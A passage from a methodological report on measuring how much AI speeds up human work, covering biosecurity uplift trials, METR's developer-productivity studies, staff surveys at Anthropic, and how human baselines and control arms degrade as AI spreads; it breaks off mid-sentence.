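The guess was close for cell culture and far too high for the other two tasks. The researchers had also expected 40.4% of the LLM arm to complete all three tasks. Surveyed subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) were less optimistic but still predicted 12% for controls and 27% for the LLM arm.

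These errors left the trial with less statistical power than planned, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. About 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The researchers calculate that, with a control rate of 6.6%, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a success rate of roughly 12% in the LLM arm. Even for a tripling of the odds, to a rate of roughly 17%, the chance was 73%. So the finding of no difference on the main outcome is weak evidence that language models made no difference.

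Future trials will face a worse version of the same problem. Researchers can take the expected control rate from a pilot or an earlier trial, but if search tools have changed since then, that rate may be out of date before they recruit anyone.

### A control arm that relied on trust

A second study from the same period found far more uplift with a looser control arm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports work by Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants worked entirely on a computer ("in silico") on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the treatment condition, they could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. Models of the same generation were available in the Active Site trial.

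Zhang and colleagues told people in the control condition not to use language models and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which shows links without an AI Overview. The study platform recorded any use of its own models, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out AI use elsewhere. They argue that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers.

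Average accuracy was approximately 5% for controls and over 17% for novices with language models, a factor of about three and a half. The headline result is that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the interval is labeled as one and the accuracies differ by a smaller factor. The effect is large on either measure, but it varied greatly between problem sets.

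| Problem set | Controls | Novices with LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| One coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

Novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the experts averaged 0.222. They could search the internet but not use language models, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison suggests that a novice with a chatbot and plenty of time can outscore a hurried expert without one. The models alone often scored higher still. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for novices with access to such models and 0.325 for experts.

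The study was small for such broad conclusions. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology shared the written problems, and usually only two attempted each question. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, typically one each. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary novices. A few found questions from two public problem sets online. Everyone knew which condition they were in, as in nearly all such trials.

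The ten people on the written problems alternated between conditions from one task to the next. This controls for differences in ability, because the researchers compare each person with themselves. But someone could learn some virology from a chatbot in one task and use that knowledge later when working as a control. This would raise the control scores and make the measured uplift too small.

### Why the two results differ so much

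The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial was a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an upper limit of 2.62. The computer-based study found a factor of about 3.5. The control arms might explain the gap, since they differed so much in strictness.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Firewall | Instruction to use the "Web" tab |
| Chatbot websites | Firewall on device and network | Instruction not to use them |
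| Monitoring | Browsing and app use on study devices | Model use on the study platform |
| Known or possible leaks | 4 of 76 controls reported AI use | Use off the platform is possible |

But contamination usually reduces measured uplift. Other things being equal, the study with the looser control arm should have found less uplift than the other study, yet it found far more.

The tasks are a better explanation. Most of the computer-based problems asked for an answer in text or code, so a participant could do well by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, a participant with a correct answer still had to carry out the procedure by hand for days without contaminating anything. The models' answers were also often wrong on the cloning task, where participants needed exact DNA sequences and matching materials.

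Results within each study support this explanation, since the control rules stayed the same while the tasks changed. In the Active Site trial, the ratio of success rates ranged from 0.85 for cloning to 1.58 for a measurement task, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the spread. The contrast is sharper in the computer-based study, where people from the same group did the coding tasks and the Long-Form Virology problem, yet the ratio was 4.7 on one coding task and 0.9 on Long-Form Virology. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for the virology problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the work, finding the right source. A mistake in that problem's instructions makes its scores less reliable, but the suggestion is plausible. It implies that giving a control arm one well-chosen document can affect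 its results more than putting it behind a firewall.

Effort could also explain part of the gap. In the computer-based study, people could stop once they judged they were making no more progress, and the controls' scores hardly improved over time. If controls gave up early because the problems seemed hopeless without AI, their scores would understate what a determined novice could do with a search engine. Separating these explanations properly would require running both kinds of task under the same control rules. Neither study included an arm with AI Overviews switched on, which would have shown how much they help.

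### Trials by AI companies

Anthropic has run several trials of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "only basic internet resources", and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. (OpenAI's study from early 2024 evidently did not count.)

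According to Anthropic's account, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only controls and made substantially fewer critical failures. For the 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, gives an average score of 0.27 for the controls and 0.68, about 2.5 times as high, for the highest-scoring condition, which used Mythos Preview as an agent.

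If AI in search is making control groups stronger, a company's control scores should ideally rise from one trial to the next. Anthropic's trials are poorly suited to showing this because too much else changed between them.

| | Acquisition-planning trial, 2025 | Mythos Preview trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Contractors | Biologists with PhDs |
| Size | 8 to 10 per group | 6 controls, 22 people with a model |
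| Task | A plan for acquiring a weapon | A laboratory protocol |
| Time | Up to two days | 16 hours |
| Control arm | Basic internet resources | Internet only |

A higher control score in the second trial could mean that search had improved, but it could equally mean that biologists with PhDs know more biology than contractors do. Small groups also make real changes hard to detect. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a company repeats the same trial a year later, again with six controls. The two control averages would have to differ by about 0.17 to reach the usual level of statistical significance. A rise from 0.27 to 0.40 would be a big change in what people can do with a search engine, but the company probably couldn't distinguish it from chance.

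The control condition, "basic internet resources", also leaves unclear whether people could read an AI Overview. In explaining its trials, Anthropic argues that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. That was a good reason to use an ordinary internet control when search returned only links. In 2026 it is a reason to leave AI answers in, because most people now get them when they search unless they take steps to avoid them. However, the company's general baseline of 2023 tools would require removing those answers.

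MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risks, urges the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants. Larger groups would make control scores more precise, and repeating a task under the same rules would make those scores comparable across trials.

### What a firewall leaves in place

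A firewall can block an AI Overview because the overview appears in a known place on a known page, but it cannot single out ordinary web pages that people wrote with a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI tools they knew of, including Reddit's AI answer service, but let controls read Reddit itself, where any post might contain advice from a chatbot. Neither of the two large biology studies measured how much of what its controls read came from AI. It is also unclear whether AI-written pages help or hinder controls, since some explain a procedure clearly and others confidently repeat mistakes.

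AI may also change which human-written pages exist. Many websites depend on advertising, so they lose income when AI Overviews keep readers on Google. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog that shut down after AI Overviews arrived and its traffic fell by 90%. If enough specialist sites close, a control group in 2028 will have a poorer web than people had in 2023, even if researchers hide the AI summaries with a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen built.

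Some participants in the Active Site trial had presumably already studied science with a chatbot's help, since most were undergraduates in the summer of 2025. The researchers asked about earlier experience with language models. Among controls, one standard deviation more experience was associated with 1.35 times the odds of succeeding at the cell task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 2.17, so this could easily be chance. The question also measured familiarity with the tools, which is a poor guide to how much biology participants had learned from them.

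Random assignment spreads such knowledge evenly across the arms, so the comparison within a trial remains fair. But the controls may still know things a novice in 2021 would not have known. In a study of what AI as a whole has added since then, however good the firewall was, that knowledge would raise the control arm's success rate and lead the study to underestimate the change.

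## What happens when people will not work without AI?

A trial that blocks AI with a firewall still needs participants who agree to work without it, and many programmers no longer do. In early 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported that its latest trial of AI coding tools had produced unreliable results, mainly because many developers refused to work without the tools or found ways to avoid doing so. METR had run a similar trial a year earlier, before such refusals became common.

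### The first trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each of the 246 tasks to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Because the developers defined the tasks first, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into three.

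When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after working in both conditions they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

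The result applies only to people working on mature code they already knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings or later models. But the gap between belief and measurement matters for what follows, because most substitutes for a control arm depend on what people believe.

In this trial, "AI disallowed" meant that developers couldn't use generative AI, including language-model autocomplete such as GitHub Copilot. They could still use search engines, even though some search results include AI output, and older kinds of autocomplete.

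A few years earlier, Copilot was the treatment. In an experiment that Becker's team cites, Peng and colleagues found that developers with AI assistance built a simple web server 56% faster. The people "without AI" in such experiments had an ordinary editor, which already completed words and function names. A developer who gives up AI agents in 2026 but keeps Copilot might call that working without AI, though they would have been in the treatment group in the earlier experiments.

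### A control condition that people avoid

The second study began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The new projects were more varied, and some were smaller and less mature. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
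| Ten of the original developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Someone who needs 18% less time works about 1.22 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero change in time. Even so, the original developers' estimate changed by 37 percentage points, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly describes it as essentially unchanged.

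METR nevertheless called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speedup, partly because of problems with recruitment. More developers than before said they were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and those who refused tended to expect the most from it. If their expectations were right, the study lost the people AI helps most and so understated the speedup. The lower pay probably drove some developers away too. METR judges from interviews and surveys that rising expectations mattered more, but it changed the pay at the same time, so the trial itself can't separate the two causes.

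Developers who did join could still withhold tasks from random assignment. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes AI look less useful than it is.

Other developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI. One person finished none of them. This biases the result in a direction that depends on which tasks people abandon. If they give up on the longest ones, the average time without AI is too low and the trial understates the speedup. If they drop quick jobs that hardly seem worth doing by hand, the trial overstates it. The first seems more likely, but nobody can tell from the finished tasks alone.

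Working time also became harder to measure. A developer might set an agent to work, switch to an unrelated job and come back half an hour later. Logging the whole half hour makes AI look slow, while logging only the minutes spent writing instructions can leave out the time lost switching between jobs. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. That could bias the estimate in either direction.

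### How withheld tasks can halve the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 75 of them and by 50% on the other 25.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| The 75 with small savings | 75 | 67.5 | 10% |

If a developer withholds the other 25 tasks, the estimate falls by half. Randomization cannot fix this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers include in the study. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as biased.

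Now suppose that a year later AI saves half the time on 50 of the tasks and still saves 10% on the rest. The true saving has risen to 30%. If the developer withholds all 50 of the tasks with large savings, the trial will again measure a saving of only 10%. The measured uplift stays the same despite the large improvement in AI because the developer withholds more tasks as AI improves.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

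METR thinks its later estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That view depends on people having some idea which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points on average. But someone can overestimate AI's help on every task and still rank the tasks correctly.

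Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the published data allow a partial check. A reanalysis of the later study estimates a 6% speedup across all developers. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem to be of some use, but the support is modest because the reanalysis gives no margins of error for these figures, and the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a bigger contrast.

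The reanalysis also attempts a rough correction. It assumes that half of all tasks and half of all developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest estimated speedup, 25%. This raises the overall figure from 6% to about 20%. The assumptions were chosen to favour a large effect, but the result could still be too low. If developers withhold jobs that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, a 90% saving, the data contain no similar jobs to extrapolate from.

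Apart from any error due to selection, the estimate of 4% less time for the new developers could be too high by chance, and its interval allows for tasks taking 9% longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes beyond this evidence when it describes the data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". It is reasonable to believe that AI had become more helpful since early 2025, but the trial alone doesn't establish how much more.

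### Faster work and more valuable work

The withheld tasks raise a further difficulty, because people take on different work when they have AI. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) uses an example to distinguish three kinds of uplift. A software engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and making changes to code. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each kind of task.

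With AI, the engineer still produces 4 documents per day, but code changes rise from 0.8 to 4 per day.

| What the comparison measures | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old day's work | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Speed on the new day's work | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.00 |

The third figure is the largest because it is based on how long the new workload would have taken without AI, even though nobody would have chosen that workload without AI. METR shows that the three figures always come in this order if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. Its researchers use the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick.

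This partly supports the view that METR's figure is a lower bound on the gain in value. A trial without the new kinds of work comes closer to measuring the speedup on the old kinds, which should be no higher than the gain in value. But if many of the withheld jobs are Cadillac tasks, including them would raise the measured time savings far more than the estimate of useful work. METR's figure could then be a lower bound and still be fairly close to the gain in value.

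### Other ways to run the trial

METR lists six ways to continue studying the question. Each avoids some of the trouble at a cost.

| Design | Advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Effects that take months to appear, and a lot of money |
| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Nobody can withhold a task | Work that developers chose and know well |
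| Assigning whole developers to use AI or not | Less choice over individual tasks | More developers who refuse to join, and statistical power |
| Records of ordinary work | Large samples of real work | A randomized control arm |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover many workplaces | Measurement of what people actually did |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need for people to give up AI | The effect on people's own work |

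Fixed tasks look like the best remedy for withholding, but people can still refuse to take part. Higher pay should persuade more of them, though it becomes expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, the job that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. People who accept may also be out of practice at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful.

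In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied enormously and employers receive much of the benefit of faster work. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. That would also create a control arm, though probably one of people who would miss AI least.

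### Asking people to imagine the control arm

In the same survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. One question about value was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

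The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, as expected from the document-and-code example. A question about speed is also ambiguous, since "without AI" might refer to the jobs people would have done anyway or to the jobs they do now. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff use the second meaning when they answer the company's surveys, which would inflate the results.

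Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Both results could be true, because the survey's respondents were mostly different people doing different work. But the trial's developers had expected a speedup of about the same size, which suggests that the survey's respondents also overestimated how much AI helped them.

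METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR leans towards the explanation that these staff knew about the first trial and corrected for overconfidence, though they may have corrected too much. METR also looked closely at seven people who answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample also has problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although far more of its staff and their contacts did.

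A survey can still be useful if researchers repeat the same questions with the same people, because steady exaggeration would largely cancel out of the trend. But the exaggeration may not be steady, because someone who last programmed without AI in 2023 remembers the experience less clearly each year, and a recent graduate may never have had it.

### Transcripts and code counts

Estimating uplift from records of work done with AI avoids some of the problems of relying on people's memory. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time its staff had spent, which it estimated by counting the ten-minute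 periods in which they typed a message.

The resulting speedup ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across people. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two main agents on active days. METR's trials of one task at a time could miss some of the gain from running agents in parallel.

This method replaces the control arm with an AI system's guesses. METR compared 34 of them with human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, more often too high than too low. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. If a researcher spends four hours coding at 4 times the usual speed and four hours in meetings at normal speed, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, so the speedup for the whole day is 2.5. Some of the coding would also never have happened without AI. For one staff member whose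 work METR checked, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper bound.

Another option is to count what people produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, used an economic model to infer the gain in research output. If *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, the simplest version is:

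research uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, this gives √8, or about 2.8. The answer changes little when Kwa varies how easily coding can replace other research work. If coding is a poor substitute, for example, researchers must have become extremely fast at it to produce 8 times as much, which frees many hours for everything else.

The quality of the extra code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure, which he calls sketchy, is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before. If so, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times. A version of the model in which AI helps most with less important code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, but this assumes that researchers don't write code just because it has become easy or fun.

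The years 2021–2024 are also an imperfect no-AI baseline, because chatbots and coding assistants were already spreading. If these tools had raised Anthropic's output by 2024, the eightfold figure leaves out that part of AI's contribution. Hiring also changes whose work is included in the company's average output.

Broader records have similar limits. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A count of finished code alone would leave out the work that AI had shifted to reviewers and to the people who fix failures.

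### What laboratories mean by "no AI"

AI companies want to know how much their models speed up their own research, since faster research could produce dangerous capabilities sooner. Anthropic has often asked its staff. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* recounts a late 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, in which staff reported a 50% productivity boost (1.5 times). According to Kwa, the median self-report was 4 times in March 2026. By October, self-reports averaged about 12 times, but that figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji.

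These figures don't form a trend because the samples and questions changed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there gave little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. A researcher hired in 2025 may never have done the job without AI, which would leave them no personal baseline for comparison.

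Even a careful answer needs a definition of uplift, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a demanding one. Anthropic would have to be equally happy with its present situation or with one in which its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and holding meetings as well as coding. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that helpful. Under this definition, "no AI" describes an imaginary company whose staff have lost every AI tool, including those they had used for years.

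Research also needs computing power for experiments, so speeding up researchers does not speed up research by the same amount. Kwa uses a rough formula in which the overall pace rises with researcher speed to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. A researcher uplift of 2.8 would multiply the pace by about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This helps reconcile large gains for individuals with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

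By November the overall estimate had risen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. An index combining many benchmarks gave a main estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

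Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the staff's 12-fold figure fits this doubling surprisingly well. In her model, new ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up, so researchers would need to be roughly 10 times as fast to sustain a doubled pace. But under Kwa's formula, researchers who were 12 times as fast would make the pace of progress nearly 4 times as fast. The agreement Cotra finds therefore depends heavily on the model and is weak evidence that the staff polls are accurate.

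METR's doubling compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, but sources describe that past differently. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, while Brinsa gives a comparison period of 19 months. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much to the research. Brinsa notes that progress may have been slow before late 2025. If so, the speedup would look larger when measured against that period than against the fastest earlier one.

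The comparison with the past also includes other changes, such as hiring. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Suppose the earlier pace was 1, without any help from AI, and the current pace is 2. Without AI, the current pace would be 1.2, so Anthropic would be moving twice as fast as before, but only about 1.67 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would today without AI. If AI was already helping during the earlier period, 1.67 is too low. METR's first trial, in which early-2025 AI tools slowed developers down, suggests that this help may have been small, but those developers were maintaining open-source projects rather than training AI models.

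## Do human reference scores stay valid?

Many evaluations of AI models have no control arm. Evaluators test a group of people once, record their average score or completion time, and compare new models with this human baseline for years. This is much cheaper than running a new trial for every model, and evaluators don't have to keep finding people who will work without AI. But the baseline depends on who those people were and what conditions they worked in, and other researchers tend to leave out these details when they copy the number.

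### How test conditions change the score

Anyone who makes a human baseline has to choose the participants, how many to test, their tools, the time limit and the pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the one the model took. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard. It found that developers reported many of the recommended details inconsistently, and that a few appeared in none of the reports.

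Academic benchmarks, too, often report human baselines poorly or not at all. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit for the people tested, and one stated the screen resolution.

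To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues recruited 100 people online and had them answer questions from ten of these benchmarks under four conditions. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| How long people saw the image | When they saw the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
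| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models the researchers tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first row and only 6 beat those in the last. A developer could therefore make its model look better or worse than people by choosing a different human baseline, without misreporting anything. Human accuracy also depended on the number of answer options, falling by 16 to 21 points when the researchers restored the original two to five options for 192 of the questions.

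One benchmark, which asks about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. People in the study by Kang and colleagues scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap.

The choice of people can matter even more. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were skilled professionals but had never seen the code before.

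Small groups of experts also make a baseline imprecise. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five experts has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. With fifty experts, the margin is about 3 points.

### Online participants who use AI

Researchers recruit many baseline participants through websites that pay small amounts for short tasks. These participants may use AI without telling the researchers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on one such site, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, used a language model to summarize a text.

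In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid people $1.25 to take a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and recorded when they typed, pasted or switched browser tabs. Over 80% of the people on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer, compared with under 10% on Prolific, another recruitment site. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm AI use with certainty, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

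Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers detected no AI use among the 50 people they asked. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the answers got worse. People have little reason to cheat on a survey about drones except to save time, but they have a stronger reason to cheat on a baseline test that pays a bonus for correct answers.

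The 2025 figures could already be out of date, because AI agents that operate a web browser were not yet generally available. Xu and Malkin saw no participants using them. When the researchers tried such agents, the agents often but not always identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

AI use pulls the human score towards the AI's score, as contamination does in a control arm. If people would score 60% unaided, AI scores 90%, and 40% of participants hand in AI answers, the human baseline becomes 72%. A model that also scores 90% will appear to lead people by 18 points when its real lead is 30. On a task where AI does worse than people, the same cheating would lower the human baseline and make the model look better against people than it is.

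### Experts who may use anything except AI

Experts in a supervised test are less likely to break the rules, but rules that allow internet searches may now let them use AI. For example, experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. They worked under a tight time limit and could search the internet but not use language models.

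Developers still use this score as a reference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 21.1% for the experts and 52% for the language model Beam, which tied for third among 13 models. A reader who sees only these two numbers could easily assume that the experts had no time limit.

Experts who followed the same instructions today would often see AI-written answers in their search results. Suppose they took the answer from an AI summary on one question in five, and half of those answers were right. If they still got 22% of the other questions right, their average would rise from 22% to about 28%. The evaluator could label both scores "experts without AI", but only the 22% score would come close to measuring how experts perform without it.

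Keeping the old score avoids this problem, and the score is still a fair account of what experts could do at the time. But it is misleading to present it as what experts can do now. Experts with chatbots might well score much higher, so the finding that novices with AI outscored these experts does not mean that expertise no longer helps.

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's score on a related test about human pathogens as 61%, against a human comparison point of 31%, which SecureBio describes as above the median expert's score. The experts answered only questions chosen to match their own specialities, while the models answered the full set. An expert who took the whole test would probably do worse, so the comparison may understate Beam's lead over any one person. But it is less informative about how Beam compares with a team of specialists, each answering the questions they know best.

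### Doctors who get used to AI

Even if researchers keep AI away from everyone they test, those people may have become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. Hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

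A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to about 22%, according to the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. A fall that large would be unlikely by chance (P < 0.01). If the doctors had become less skilled or less attentive, the loss would be serious, because missed adenomas can become cancers.

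However, the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. It compared two periods, and in the later one patients may have had fewer adenomas and doctors may have been busier or more tired. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

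| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had more practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that period.

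The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't justify dismissing the Polish one. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. For beginners, the effect might even be positive. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, though, differences in talent could easily produce such a result. Spotting polyps on a screen is also a narrow skill, so none of these studies is much of a guide to whether programmers or laboratory biologists are losing their skills.

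If unaided skill does fall, AI will look more useful. For example, if doctors with AI found adenomas in 30% of examinations, that would be 1.6 points above the Polish doctors' earlier unaided rate of 28.4%, but about 8 points above their later unaided rate of about 22%. AI would seem to help more when measured against the later rate, although patients would be hardly better off than before AI arrived.

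The same thing can happen to a model that works alone. A model that found adenomas in 25% of examinations would have been worse than the doctors before AI was introduced and better than them afterwards.

### Completion times as a baseline

Some baselines record how long people take instead of how well they score. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

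Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to each model's results:

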